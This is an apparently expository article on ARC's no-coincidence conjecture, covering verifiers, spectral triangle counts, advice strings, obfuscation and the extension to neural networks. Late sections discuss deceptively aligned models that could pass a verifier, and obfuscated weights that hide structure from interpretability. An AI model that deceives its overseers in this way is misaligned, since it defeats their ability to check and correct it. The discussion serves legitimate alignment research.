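Summed over every size from $n = 16$ upwards, the earlier count gives an expected number of chance examples of about $10^{-555}$, so such luck is extremely improbable. But the count treats circuits as random permutations, and a small expected number doesn't rule out any particular circuit. For a single size, a computer with unlimited time could settle the matter by checking every circuit. There are infinitely many sizes, however, and ARC expects that no finite argument covers them all. Its researchers cite John Conway's paper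 *On Unsettleable Arithmetical Problems*, which uses the word "probvious" for statements with a convincing heuristic argument.

Independence would also be hard to recognize. Once we fix a verifier, a limit on the length of its strings, and a size from which both clauses should hold, the claim that the verifier works amounts to an infinite series of finite checks, one for each size. If the claim is false, one of the checks fails, and that failure disproves the claim within ZFC. So if ZFC can't refute the claim, the claim is true. A proof that the claim is independent would also prove that the verifier works, which by assumption takes more than ZFC, so mathematicians working only within ZFC would just keep failing to find a proof.

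Another commenter saw unprovable truths as a threat to the conjecture. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic leaves some truths unproved. The commenter expected any system of heuristic arguments to similarly fail to explain some truths, which would look like coincidences without reasons.

The most direct way to build such a coincidence fails. Let $D$ be a circuit that outputs 1 exactly when its input encodes a derivation of a contradiction from ZFC. If ZFC is consistent, $D$ never outputs 1, so the reversible circuit that the hardness proof builds from $D$ has property P at every size. By Gödel's theorem, ZFC then cannot prove this for all sizes at once. But the reversible circuit leaves $2n$ of its $3n$ bits unchanged, so a verifier can accept it as structured without knowing whether ZFC is consistent. To threaten the conjecture, the commenter would need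 unprovable truths whose circuits look random even to a verifier with a helpful string. Nobody has produced any or shown that none exist.

ARC thinks it is realistic to find a specific verifier that probably satisfies the conjecture, even if nobody can ever prove that it does. This could be more useful to ARC than a proof, because a verifier with good heuristic arguments for it would give researchers a language of explanations to study, which they would not get from a proof that relied on a trick.

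### What the arrival of a proof would suggest

If ARC is right about independence, a proof from the usual axioms is unlikely in the case ARC cares about, where every circuit with property P has structure that a verifier can read. This difficulty doesn't apply to a proof by a trick, so news of a proof would be evidence that the conjecture is true for an uninteresting reason.

The strength of this evidence depends on how sure one is about independence. Suppose the conjecture is true, with a 10% chance that the reason is uninteresting, and that an uninteresting reason would give a 50% chance of a proof within ten years. If an interesting reason would give a 2% chance, finding a proof in that time raises the probability that the reason is uninteresting from 10% to 74%. If it would give a 20% chance, that probability rises only to 22%. These inputs are invented, but they show that the inference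 needs near-certainty about independence, and ARC says only "probably".

The inference also matters only until someone reads the proof and sees what the verifier does. Mathematicians used to read a proof before they believed it. Now that AI systems produce proofs that computers can check, mathematicians may be confident that a theorem is true well before they understand why.

This happened in October 2026 with the exponential-time hypothesis, the conjecture that any algorithm for 3-SAT, a standard problem about logical formulas, takes time exponential in the number of variables. OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October, with a machine-checked proof. Two days later, Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) treated the hypothesis as false, although its author had not verified the proof. By then Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler versions of the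 proof, and OpenAI had arranged for three complexity theorists to study the original.

Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the paper's parameters that the new algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses. This can't be seen from the theorem alone. No computer could store a larger input, so the algorithm refutes the hypothesis but never saves time in practice. A proof of the no-coincidence conjecture could similarly give a verifier that uses brute force on every circuit anyone could build and uses the explanation string only on larger circuits.

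A proof could exist even though the verifier reads real structure if property P forced some measurable feature on every circuit that has it. Circuits that have P by luck would then have the feature too, so they would not block the proof. Nobody knows of such a feature for property P, but ARC's theorem about triangles relies on a feature of this kind.

### A theorem about triangles

The random graphs in ARC's theorem have three groups of $n$ points, and each possible line between groups appears with probability $p$, around $n^{-0.5}$. For $n = 10{,}000$ and $p = 0.01$, there are $10^{12}$ possible triangles, and each appears with probability $10^{-6}$. The expected number of triangles is therefore a million, with a standard deviation of about 2,000. As $n$ increases, the mean and the variance both grow like $n^{1.5}$.

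ARC's threshold for an outrageous number of triangles is slightly above $n^{1.75}$. Since the standard deviation grows like $n^{0.75}$, the threshold is slightly more than $n$ standard deviations above the mean. If the number of triangles were normally distributed, such an excess would be so unlikely that we would not expect it in any of the $2^{3n^2}$ possible graphs.

The normal distribution badly underestimates the true probability, for the same reason that $e^{-2^n}$ underestimates how many circuits have property P. At $n = 10{,}000$, it gives ten million triangles a probability of about $10^{-4{,}400{,}000}$. But choosing 208 points from each group and drawing every line between them also produces that many triangles. This takes about 130,000 specific lines, which all appear with probability around $10^{-260{,}000}$, vastly higher than the normal distribution's estimate. Graphs with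 such an excess are therefore much more likely to have it because of some structure than because of chance spread evenly across the graph.

The verifier detects this structure with linear algebra. Let $A$ be the $n \times n$ matrix with a 1 for each line between the first two groups and a 0 elsewhere, and let $B$ and $C$ be the matrices for the second and third groups and for the third and first. The number of triangles is $\mathrm{tr}(ABC)$, the sum of the diagonal entries of the product. Subtracting $p$ from every entry gives $\bar A$, $\bar B$ and $\bar C$, which record how the graph departs from its average.

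The spectral norm $\lVert \bar A \rVert$ is the largest value of $u^{T} \bar A v$ over all vectors $u$ and $v$ of length 1. The vectors that reach this maximum, called singular vectors, show where the lines are unusually concentrated. In a random graph the norm is about $2\sqrt{np(1-p)}$, which grows like $n^{0.25}$ and is about 20 in the example.

The threshold comes from the inequality

$$\mathrm{tr}(\bar A \bar B \bar C) \le \lVert \bar A \rVert \cdot \lVert \bar B \rVert_F \cdot \lVert \bar C \rVert_F,$$

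where $\lVert \bar B \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $\bar B$. With about $pn^2$ lines between each pair of groups, this is about $n^{0.75}$. If the spectral norms are no larger than in a random graph, the right-hand side is around

$$n^{0.25} \times n^{0.75} \times n^{0.75} = n^{1.75}.$$

Putting the subtracted averages back adds the expected $n^{1.5}$ triangles and some smaller terms. A graph with many more than $n^{1.75}$ triangles must therefore have an unusually large spectral norm for at least one pair of groups.

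The explanation string specifies that pair of groups and the two singular vectors. The verifier computes $u^{T} \bar A v$, or the same expression for $\bar B$ or $\bar C$, and accepts if the result is clearly above the random value, say above 25 for $n = 10{,}000$. By the inequality, every graph with more than about 33 million triangles has a string that the verifier accepts. A random graph has no such string, since no choice of vectors can give more than the norm.

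The theorem would be trivial if the verifier could take polynomial rather than linear time, because the verifier could then ignore the string and count the triangles. In the example, the verifier goes through about a million lines, whereas a straightforward count takes about 100 million steps.

So this is a proved no-coincidence theorem with an explicit verifier that reads real structure. To see how little the structure may explain, take an ordinary random graph with $n = 10{,}000$, choose 50 points in the first group and 50 in the second, and draw all 2,500 lines between them. Let $u$ and $v$ put equal weight on the chosen points and none elsewhere. Then

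$$u^{T} \bar A v = \frac{2{,}500 \times 0.99}{50} = 49.5,$$

far above the random 20, and the verifier accepts. But about 25 of those lines were there already, and each of the 2,475 new ones completes on average $np^2 = 1$ triangle. The graph gains about 2,475 triangles on top of a million, or 1.2 standard deviations. The block is real and the verifier is right to call the graph unusual, but the number of triangles is entirely ordinary.

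The verifier also shows why the Alignment Research Center found this setting too simple. A single kind of structure covers every case, so the verifier needs no language to describe others. It could nearly do without the string too, since standard methods compute singular vectors quickly. For circuits, ARC expects a formal language that can express many kinds of structure.

The extensions by Vaintrob and Bhatt didn't change this assessment. For polygons with $k$ sides, the $k$ groups form a ring with lines only between neighbouring groups, and the count is $\mathrm{tr}(A_1 A_2 \cdots A_k)$, so nearly the same argument applies.

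A quantity can be very hard to compute and still have coincidences with simple explanations, and the permanent of a matrix is an example. Each way of choosing one entry from each row and each column gives a product, and the permanent is the sum of these products. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) recalls Leslie Valiant's theorem that computing the permanent is as hard as counting the solutions to an NP problem, even when all entries are 0 or 1. The November proofs of VP ≠ VNP showed that no polynomial-size circuit of additions and multiplications can compute it. But the permanent of an $n \times n$ matrix is never larger than the $n$th power of its spectral norm, so a large enough permanent again forces a large norm.

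ARC's argument for independence does not apply to the triangle theorem, because the inequality holds for every graph, including those that have many triangles by chance. A similar inequality for circuits would make the conjecture provable and provide an explicit verifier. However, the feature the verifier detected might account for only a small part of property P, just as the block of 50 by 50 points accounts for only a small part of the million triangles.

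## The existence of an explanation and the means of finding it

In the triangle theorem, a computer can work out the explanation string from the graph alone, because singular vectors are easy to compute. The conjecture about circuits comes with no such method. Its completeness clause states that every circuit with property P has an accepted string, and someone could prove this without being able to write down the string for any circuit of interest.

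The Alignment Research Center (ARC) treats the existence of an explanation and the means of finding it as separate problems. Its plan in *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* has three steps: formally define what an explanation is, find explanations for a model's important behaviours, and check whether a given instance of a behaviour happens because of a particular explanation. The author has some intuition for why the first and third steps should be possible, but no simple story for the second, and calls it a "natural candidate for the main technical risk". A proof of the conjecture would mostly help with the first step.

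### What the string may depend on

Suppose $V$ is a verifier that satisfies the conjecture. There are three different claims one could make about its strings:

- Existence: for every circuit $C$ with property P, there is a string π such that $V$ accepts $C$ with π. Each circuit can have its own string.
- Shared string: for every circuit size $m$, there is a single string $a_m$, of length polynomial in $m$, such that $V$ accepts every circuit of that size with property P when given $a_m$.
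- Finder: there is a single polynomial-time algorithm $F$ such that $V$ accepts every circuit $C$ with property P when given $F(C)$.

The conjecture claims only that an explanation exists. ARC's term "advice string" can be misleading, because complexity theorists use "advice" for a string shared by all inputs of the same length, which is why it is also called nonuniform advice. Richard Karp and Richard Lipton introduced that notion in 1980. The class P/poly consists of the yes-or-no questions that a polynomial-time algorithm can answer with the help of polynomial-length advice of this kind.

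A finder is the most useful of the three. Given $F$, one can build a new verifier that ignores its string, computes $F(C)$ and runs $V$ on the result. Any string, even an empty one, then works for every circuit with property P, so a finder also provides a shared string. A string that works for all circuits of a given size works for each of them, so a shared string implies existence.

Nearly all complexity theorists believe that the reverse steps fail in general. Every network that contains a large group of mutual friends has a list of names that proves it, but no single list works for all networks, and knowing that a list exists doesn't make it easier to find. If an efficient algorithm could always find a proof when one exists, P would equal NP. If a shared string could always take the place of the individual proofs, perhaps with a different verifier, P/poly would contain all of NP. Karp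 and Lipton showed that this would collapse the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of classes built on top of NP and coNP, making all classes from some level on equal. Most complexity theorists believe that the levels are all different.

A proof of the conjecture therefore provides a shared string or a finder only if it uses something special about property P or the verifier. In the triangle theorem, the special feature is that the strings solve an easy linear algebra problem.

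### Advice that nobody can compute

A shared string can exist even if no algorithm can produce it. Number all computer programs 1, 2, 3, and so on, and let a string of $m$ ones stand for the question "does program $m$ ever halt?" There is only one question of each length, so one bit of advice per length is enough to answer it, 1 if the program halts and 0 if it doesn't. The set of halting programs, written in this way, is therefore in P/poly. But Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts, so no algorithm can compute these bits.

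Anyone who has the verifier and a bound on the length of a circuit's explanation strings can find an accepted string, if one exists, by trying every string up to that length. The obstacle is the time this takes. At $n = 20$, it takes about 186,000 bits to specify one of ARC's random circuits. If the explanation string were equally long, a blind search would have up to $2^{186{,}000}$ candidates to try. Checking property P directly is far faster, because it only requires running the circuit on the $2^{40}$ (about a trillion) inputs that end in 20 zeros.

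The halting example is more relevant to a proof of a nonuniform version of the conjecture, in which the verifier needs a shared string $a_m$ for each circuit size in addition to the explanation string π for the particular circuit. Such a proof would fall short of the conjecture as ARC states it, which requires one program that works for circuits of every size. It would still show that every circuit with property P has a short string that passes a fast check, and that most random circuits have none. This would support the no-coincidence principle nearly as well as a proof of the full conjecture, but the verifier couldn't be used on circuits of a given size until someone supplied the shared string for that size.

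Unlike the halting bits, a suitable $a_m$ is always computable. If the size and all the length bounds are fixed, checking both clauses is a finite task, so a computer with unlimited time could test candidates one by one until one passed. At $n = 20$, however, testing even one candidate this way would mean going through about $10^{56{,}000}$ circuits.

How useful a nonuniform verifier would be in practice depends on how rare the good strings are. In the best case, almost every string is good. Suppose the verifier is a randomized algorithm, and that a circuit and its explanation string together take up $\ell$ bits. Suppose also that, for each such pair, the verifier is wrong on at most a fraction $2^{-\ell-20}$ of its possible random choices. There are $2^{\ell}$ pairs, so a single set of random choices, fixed in advance, gives a wrong verdict on at least one pair with probability at most $2^{-20}$,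 or about one in a million. One could then toss coins to get $a_m$ and be almost certain that it works. Leonard Adleman used this argument in 1978 to show that shared advice can replace randomness.

In the worst case, only a few strings work and nobody has a practical way to recognize them. The theorem would then establish that explanations exist at every size, but nobody could check one at sizes too large for brute force.

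### A short explanation that takes too long to find

A pseudorandom generator is a fast algorithm that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a much longer one that no efficient test can distinguish from random bits. If a generator turns a 128-bit seed into a million bits, the output looks like a million coin tosses, but the seed is a very short explanation of it. A verifier can check a proposed seed by running the generator and comparing the result with the output.

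There are at most $2^{128}$ possible outputs among the $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ strings of a million bits, so a truly random string has a seed with probability at most $2^{-999{,}872}$. The analogues of both clauses hold, because every output has a seed that the verifier accepts and almost no random string does.

Finding the seed by blind search takes up to $2^{128}$ trials, or about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$. A machine that tried a billion billion seeds per second could need ten trillion years. A badly designed generator might allow a faster method, but a secure one can't, because any fast method for recovering seeds could also be used to tell the generator's output from random strings. The test would be to run the method on a string and check whether the seed it returns reproduces that string.

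Nobody has proved that secure generators exist, and if P = NP, which is still an open question, they don't. "Is there a seed that starts with 0 and produces this output?" is an NP question. If a polynomial-time algorithm could answer all such questions, the answers to 128 of them would reveal a 128-bit seed, one bit at a time. The same procedure would find, in polynomial time, an accepted explanation string for any circuit that has one.

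The seed also shows that a short explanation can be very hard to find. A long explanation can be easy to find, as the Alignment Research Center illustrates with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. The rules fit into perhaps 200 bits, but the explanation for some regularity in the grid might be a particular pattern of 250 cells. There are $2^{250}$ such patterns, so trying them one by one is hopeless. But a pattern can cause a noticeable regularity only if it often arises by chance, as gliders (small patterns that travel across the grid) do. Someone who watches as many random cells as the simulation computes should therefore come across the pattern at about the time it starts to have a noticeable effect.

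ARC conjectures that something similar is true of models: finding an explanation never takes much more compute than finding and running the model. The post describes this as plausible and says that ARC had found no clear counterexamples. A pseudorandom generator poses a problem when only its output is available, but it is not a counterexample if the search can follow the computation from the start, because the search then has access to the seed.

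### How cryptography could rule out a finder

The seed example generalizes to circuits with property P. Suppose a fast algorithm $S$, called a sampler, turns a string of random bits $r$ into a reversible circuit $S(r)$ that has property P. Suppose also that no efficient test, even one that can read every gate, can distinguish the sampler's circuits from those that ARC's recipe for random circuits produces.

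If there were a finder $F$, one could test a circuit $C$ by computing $F(C)$ and running the verifier $V$ on $C$ with that string.

- If $C$ comes from the sampler, it has property P, so the finder produces an accepted string and the test always accepts.
- If $C$ is a random circuit, the test accepts with probability at most 1%, because the soundness clause says that 99% of random circuits have no accepted string for the finder to produce.

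Both $F$ and $V$ run in polynomial time, so this test efficiently distinguishes the two kinds of circuit, which contradicts the assumption about the sampler. Hence no finder exists for any choice of verifier.

An imperfect finder would not help much. If a finder succeeded on just 5% of the sampler's circuits, the test would accept 5% of those and at most 1% of random ones, and a few hundred circuits of each kind would be enough to reveal the difference. Any efficient finder must therefore fail on about 99% or more of the sampler's circuits. If the verifier had a lower error rate, accepting only one random circuit in a million, no efficient finder could succeed on noticeably more than one in a million of the sampler's circuits.

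The same reasoning rules out a shared string if the sampler's circuits also look random to tests that can use different advice at each size. Cryptographers often require this. For example, Canetti, Chamon and colleagues define indistinguishability in *Towards general-purpose program obfuscation via local mixing* against all families of polynomial-size tests, and such a family can have a different string built in at each size. If one string $a_m$ worked for all circuits of size $m$ with property P, running $V$ with $a_m$ would be a test of this kind.

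An explanation still exists, because the sampler's random bits $r$ can serve as the explanation string. A verifier that receives $C$ and $r$ can run the sampler on $r$ and check that the result is $C$. This check accepts only circuits that the sampler can produce, all of which have property P, so adding it to any verifier that satisfies the conjecture causes no new errors. Such a sampler would therefore not be a counterexample to the conjecture or to the no-coincidence principle. Its circuits have property P for a reason, even though nobody can efficiently recover that reason from the circuit.

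This fix works only for circuits that come from a sampler. The completeness clause covers every circuit with property P, including those that no efficient procedure is known to generate. A circuit picked uniformly at random from all those with property P would come with no record of how it got the property, so any explanation string for it has to describe something in the circuit itself.

Canetti and colleagues point out a related case in which a short explanation sometimes does not exist, assuming that NP ≠ coNP. A reversible circuit can be altered by small changes that leave its function the same, such as replacing a few neighbouring gates with an equivalent group. If a short chain of such changes connected every pair of equivalent circuits of the same size, the chain would be a quickly checkable proof that the two circuits are equivalent. Deciding equivalence is coNP-complete, so NP would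 then equal coNP. Under the assumption, therefore, some equivalent pairs have no short chain between them. Two circuits made by scrambling the same original do have one, because the record of the scrambling leads from one to the other.

### Obfuscation

The natural way to build a sampler is obfuscation, which means rewriting a program to hide how it works without changing what it does. Scrambling the circuit that negates every bit until its gates look random is not enough, because anyone can run the scrambled circuit on one input and see every bit flip. A random permutation would do that with probability $2^{-3n}$. The sampler's circuits therefore have to look random both in what they compute and in how their gates are arranged.

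Designing the function that the circuit computes is the easier part. The construction starts with a pseudorandom permutation on $3n$ bits, which a fast algorithm can compute in both directions and which no efficient test can distinguish from a random permutation by running it. It will violate property P on around $2^n$ inputs. To remove a violation, the circuit swaps the offending output with its neighbour, which differs only in the last bit. The neighbour does not end in $n$ zeros, so this works unless the neighbour also came from an input ending in $n$ zeros. The circuit can check for this by running the permutation backwards and, if necessary, flip the second-to-last bit instead. The probability that both neighbours fail for at least one violation is only about $2^{-n}$.

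The repaired permutation almost certainly has property P, but running it will almost never reveal the repairs. They affect about one in $2^n$ of the inputs that end in $n$ zeros, and an even smaller fraction of other inputs. At $n = 100$, a trillion runs would have less than a one in $10^{17}$ chance of hitting an affected input.

The gates are harder to disguise, because a circuit that makes these repairs in the obvious way visibly contains gates that detect and swap outputs. The standard tool for hiding them is indistinguishability obfuscation. *Verifiable Quantum Advantage and Computation via Quantum Circuit Obfuscation* (Gheorghiu, Gupte and colleagues, 2026) defines this to mean that if two circuits of the same size compute the same function, no efficient algorithm can tell which of them a given obfuscated circuit came from. So if some equivalent circuit of that size hides a secret,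 the obfuscated version of any other hides it too. Cryptographers can construct such obfuscators from well-founded assumptions, but the overhead is too large for practical use.

Indistinguishability obfuscation alone does not rule out a finder. It makes equivalent circuits look alike, but they need not look like ARC's random circuits. If P = NP, both the obfuscation and a finder exist. The obfuscator could then replace each circuit with the smallest equivalent one, taking the first in alphabetical order if there are several, so equivalent circuits would come out identical. Ruling out a finder requires a further assumption that some problems are hard to solve, such as the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

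Nobody knows whether a suitable sampler exists, and the evidence for one is indirect. The theorem by Gay and colleagues covers only tests that examine a limited number of outputs, not every efficient test. *Pseudorandom Permutations from Random Reversible Circuits* (2024) shows that if sufficiently strong one-way functions exist, then short reversible circuits can compute pseudorandom permutations, but that definition covers only tests that run the circuit without access to its gates. Canetti and colleagues come closest to what the argument needs. They propose scrambling reversible circuits through many small replacements, and they conjecture that a long random circuit with a given function reveals almost nothing about its parts beyond that function. However, they consider circuits with a fixed function rather than property P, they warn that a key assumption may be impossible to refute efficiently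 even if it is false, and they call their security analysis "far from rigorous". Gheorghiu and colleagues report discouraging results on a similar problem. Several groups built quantum circuits with a planted output and tried to hide it by ad hoc scrambling, but in most cases others later recovered the output efficiently on ordinary computers. A suitable sampler seems plausible, but nobody has constructed one with a convincing argument for its security.

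According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, standard mechanistic analysis would be hopeless in the worst case if someone could obfuscate a model's weights in this way. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) therefore wants to watch the training process and record structure as it forms.

The distinction also affects what one can infer from a proof. Dunbar and Aaronson write that if the conjecture is true and an accurate verifier exists, that would be evidence that rare behaviours produce detectable structure, which makes interpretability feasible. That inference also requires an efficient way to find the string that the verifier checks. If a sampler of the kind described exists, its circuits contain structure that a verifier can confirm in polynomial time when given the right string, but that no efficient algorithm can detect without that string.

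A known verifier would be valuable even without a method for finding explanations. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) argues that a formal definition of explanations and a way to check them would make finding them a well-posed search problem, whereas in much of alignment even the goal is hard to define. Researchers could then develop search methods that work on many practical cases, even if they fail on deliberately scrambled circuits. ARC also expects that if finding explanations proved intractable, other approaches to interpretability would run into similar trouble, since most of them aim for explanations that people can understand, which is probably harder than finding any explanation at all.

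The verifier in the conjecture would be a poor guide in a search for an explanation, because it only accepts or rejects. Methods like gradient descent, which trains neural networks by many small improvements, need a score that rises as a guess gets better. The conjecture does not require such a score, and for some explanations there may be no useful one. With a good pseudorandom generator, a seed with one wrong bit produces a million-bit output that differs from the target in about half its bits, just as a completely wrong seed does.

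## From random circuits to trained neural networks

ARC wants explanations of language models, which have little in common with random reversible circuits. A language model works with numbers instead of bits, and its weights come from training on human text, not from a random draw. Applying the conjecture to such a model requires a version of it about neural networks and a practical way to find explanations for networks with up to a trillion weights.

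### A random baseline for networks

The conjecture about circuits rests on a calculation that property P is extremely improbable if random circuits behave like random permutations. The same calculation for neural networks requires random networks that behave like random functions. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025, revised 2026) worked out which random networks behave this way.

A neural network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by its weights, adds up the products, and applies a fixed activation function to the sum. A popular choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The weights are random before training.

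Using a standard approximation for wide networks, Dunbar and Aaronson showed that a random network gives nearly independent outputs for different inputs exactly when its activation function σ is nonlinear and averages zero over normally distributed inputs:

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1)}[\sigma(z)] = 0.$$

The S-shaped function tanh meets this condition because it is symmetric about zero. ReLU does not, since its average is $1/\sqrt{2\pi} \approx 0.399$. A shifted ReLU, which subtracts this average from the output, also meets the condition.

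To see why the average matters, follow two inputs through the network. Let $k$ be the correlation between the sums that the neurons of one layer compute for the first input and those they compute for the second. In a wide network, the correlation in the next layer depends only on $k$:

$$C(k) = c_0 + c_1 k + c_2 k^2 + c_3 k^3 + \dots$$

The coefficients depend on the activation function. They are nonnegative and add up to 1, and $c_0$ is the square of the function's average divided by the average of its square. For ReLU, $c_0 = 1/\pi$, so two uncorrelated inputs have a correlation of about 0.32 one layer later. The correlation rises because ReLU never outputs a negative number, so the outputs for both inputs have the same positive average.

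If the average is zero, so is $c_0$. For $k$ between 0 and 1, the remaining powers of $k$ are all at most $k$, so the correlation shrinks from layer to layer. The only exception is a linear activation function, for which $C(k) = k$ and the correlation stays the same.

For ReLU, the series adds up to

$$C(k) = \frac{1}{\pi}\left(\sqrt{1-k^2} + k\,(\pi - \arccos k)\right).$$

At $k = 0.5$ this is $(0.866 + 0.5 \times 2.094)/\pi = 0.609$. Shifting ReLU removes $c_0$ and scales up the other terms to compensate, which gives $(0.609 - 0.318)/(1 - 0.318) = 0.426$. Repeating the calculation shows how far apart the two functions end up:

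| Layers | Correlation with ReLU | Correlation with shifted ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

With ReLU, the correlation approaches 1, so a deep random network treats all inputs nearly alike. The same kind of collapse ruined ARC's early versions with ordinary circuits. With shifted ReLU, the correlation approaches 0. The sums in a wide network are approximately normally distributed, and jointly normal quantities with zero correlation are independent.

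### The conjecture for random networks

Dunbar and Aaronson propose a version of the conjecture for random neural networks with $n$ inputs, $n$ outputs, $n$ neurons in each hidden layer, depth proportional to $\log n$, normally distributed weights and tanh activations. The coincidence is that no input made up of 1s and −1s gives an output whose entries are all negative. As before, the conjecture is that some polynomial-time verifier accepts at least one string for every network with this property, but accepts no string for 99% of random networks.

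The depth has to grow with $n$ because some inputs are almost identical. Two inputs that differ in one of 1,000 entries have a correlation of 0.998. With shifted ReLU, the gap between them grows by a factor of at most 1.47 per layer, so it takes about 19 layers to bring the correlation down to 0.5, and more to bring it close to zero. The numbers differ for tanh, but the required depth grows like $\log n$ for both functions. The width is therefore exponential in the depth, so doubling the depth means squaring the width.

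Dunbar and Aaronson are agnostic about whether their conjecture is true, but they propose it as the "correct" analogue of ARC's. It appears to contain a counting error. Each of the $2^n$ inputs has a $2^{-n}$ chance of giving an all-negative output, so the expected number of such inputs is 1. If the outputs are independent, the chance that there are none is about $1/e$, the same as for the circuits that leave their first $n$ bits alone. The verifier would then have to accept the roughly 37% of random networks that have the supposed coincidence, while accepting at most 1% of random networks overall, which is impossible. ARC's version avoids this problem because it has $2^{2n}$ relevant inputs. Halving the number of outputs would fix the network version. With 100 inputs and 50 outputs, the expected number of all-negative outputs is $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$, so having none would again be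 an outrageous coincidence.

Dunbar and Aaronson point out a second weakness, which is harder to repair. For random reversible circuits, the known bounds on the dependence between outputs are exponentially small. For networks of width $n$, their bound is only about $1/n$, and they suspect that a better one might require exponentially wide networks. At $n = 1{,}000$ with 500 outputs, a given input produces an all-negative output with probability $2^{-500}$. A bound of about one in a thousand is far too coarse to determine how often two inputs would both do so. Assuming independence suggests that the repaired property is extremely rare, but the theorem does not prove this.

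### Trained networks against a random baseline

If the repaired conjecture were proved, its completeness clause would also cover trained networks that had the property. But nobody trains networks to avoid all-negative outputs, and there is no known way to translate a question about a language model's honesty into one about this property.

The soundness clause is a bigger problem because it only limits how many random networks the verifier accepts, and no trained network looks random. Suppose two models have the same low training loss, but one is honest and the other is deceptively aligned. A random draw is astronomically unlikely to produce either model, so a verifier could accept every network that shows signs of training and still satisfy the clause. Telling the two models apart requires a comparison between trained networks, which the conjecture doesn't include.

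Replacing the property with one that matters for safety, such as "the model never outputs a workable plan for a coup", fails for the opposite reason. Random networks output gibberish, so practically all of them have this property. The completeness clause would require the verifier to accept them, which the soundness clause forbids. ARC starts from low loss because, unlike harmlessness, it would be a coincidence in a random network.

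A commenter on ARC's post thought ARC should aim to show that its abstract conjecture implies the concrete result it needs, or is even equivalent to it. The commenter proposed a version about transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. In this version, a computable process generates random text that is much more regular than a random string of characters, and a transformer has the property if its average loss when predicting this text is low. The conjecture is again that there is a polynomial-time verifier with an accepted string for every transformer that has the property, and with none for 99% of random transformers.

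This directly targets the property ARC cares about, but it is probably too easy to satisfy. The explanation string can be the random bits from which the process generates one particular text. The verifier then generates the text, runs the transformer on it, and accepts if the loss is low. The commenter argued that a verifier can't succeed by testing the transformer on a few inputs, because a few inputs can't refute a claim about an average. But the verifier doesn't have to refute anything, because there is no limit on how many trained transformers it may wrongly accept.

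- If the average loss is low, at least one text has a loss no higher than the average, so an accepted string exists.
- A transformer with the small random weights that usually precede training spreads its predictions almost evenly over its vocabulary, whatever the text. With 50,000 possible tokens (words or pieces of words), its loss is close to $\ln 50{,}000 \approx 10.8$. If the threshold is 5, practically no random transformer has an accepted string.

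The verifier satisfies both clauses without inspecting any weights. ARC's first formulation, about circuits that always output 1, failed in a similar way. A useful version would have to exclude evidence from samples, and ARC's work on mechanistic estimators imposes that restriction.

### Facts that come from the data

Training on real text creates a further difference from circuits. A circuit contains everything needed to explain why it has property P. But a language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" ultimately because of facts about American politics, and an explanation of the model's low loss has to take those facts as given because it can't derive them from the weights.

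If an explanation may take some facts as given, it matters which ones. Suppose it took as given that the model behaves well whenever someone asks it to, on the grounds that this has held throughout training. The explanation would then assume what developers want to find out, and a deceptively aligned model would pass.

ARC used to worry about this even for purely computational tasks. It imagined that an explanation of a chess network might include the value of a queen as an unexplained fact. But if "a queen is worth nine pawns" needs no explanation, it is hard to say why "the model tells the truth" should need one. ARC has since taken the stricter view that everything in a purely computational system needs an explanation. On this view, one should be able to work out from the network and the rules of chess how much losing the queen lowers the chance of winning, more accurately than by playing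 out a number of games.

Facts about the outside world remain an exception, and ARC wants these to be as simple as possible. For example, the fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" is simple, and a model stores it in a tiny share of its parameters. But the fact that a particular model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model itself, so a search that favors simple facts should avoid it and look for a derivation instead. This answer is reasonable, but nobody has tested it. ARC intends to do so after learning to explain networks on purely computational tasks.

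### Recording structure as training adds it

Even with the right version of the conjecture for trained networks, someone would still have to find the explanations. Obfuscation could make a finished model's structure impossible to recover, so ARC wants to build the explanation alongside the model.

Training changes the weights in many small steps. Mike Winer, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, describes the plan as noting each new structure as training etches it into the weights. The explanation has to include whatever the model learns, from facts, such as the effect of a refrigerant on the ozone layer, to rules of thumb, such as which moves to consider in a certain type of Go position. If the model later bases a harmful plan on chemistry that no human knows, the explanation should contain that chemistry.

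Some people have asked Winer whether this amounts to training a second model that is honest by construction. He thinks this is very loosely correct. The company would probably still deploy the ordinary network, which is cheaper, and use the explanation to align it.

The plan requires access to training from the beginning. Most language models first learn to predict text and are then trained further to shape their behaviour. The explanation has to start in the first phase, when the only thing to explain is why the model predicts text well. It has to be rich enough that further training can adapt it to explain any behaviour of interest, just as that training adapts the model. If a company builds its new models on top of one it trained years ago, the record of the first phase doesn't exist, and ARC might have to ask the company to start from scratch.

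ARC hopes that a single explanation about as large as the model will help answer typical questions about it. For a network with a trillion parameters, the explanation would also have roughly a trillion parameters. A question that takes $n$ bits to specify may need another $n$ bits of explanation, because a very specific question can be an unusual one. Ten bits, for example, are enough to pick out the strangest of 1,024 questions.

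Even if the conjecture carried over to networks, it would give much less than this. It allows a string of any polynomial length, and each string concerns only one property. A developer with a thousand questions about the same model might need a thousand unrelated strings, whereas ARC's plan depends on one explanation that works for nearly all of them.

### What an explanation might look like

Nobody knows yet what form these explanations should take. Winer's best guess is that they are a type of compression. His example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games entirely by playing against itself. In principle, a random seed and a short program containing only the rules of the games and the learning algorithm determine all its weights.

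Compression alone is too weak a notion, because every coincidence can be compressed. Suppose only one in $2^{1000}$ possible settings of a network's weights has some property. A program could check every setting, list those with the property, and output the one at a given position on the list. The list is $2^{1000}$ times shorter than a list of all settings, so specifying a position on it takes 1,000 fewer bits than specifying the weights directly. This works for any property that a computer can check. It makes the no-coincidence principle true but uninformative, because a network's position on the list doesn't explain why the network has the property.

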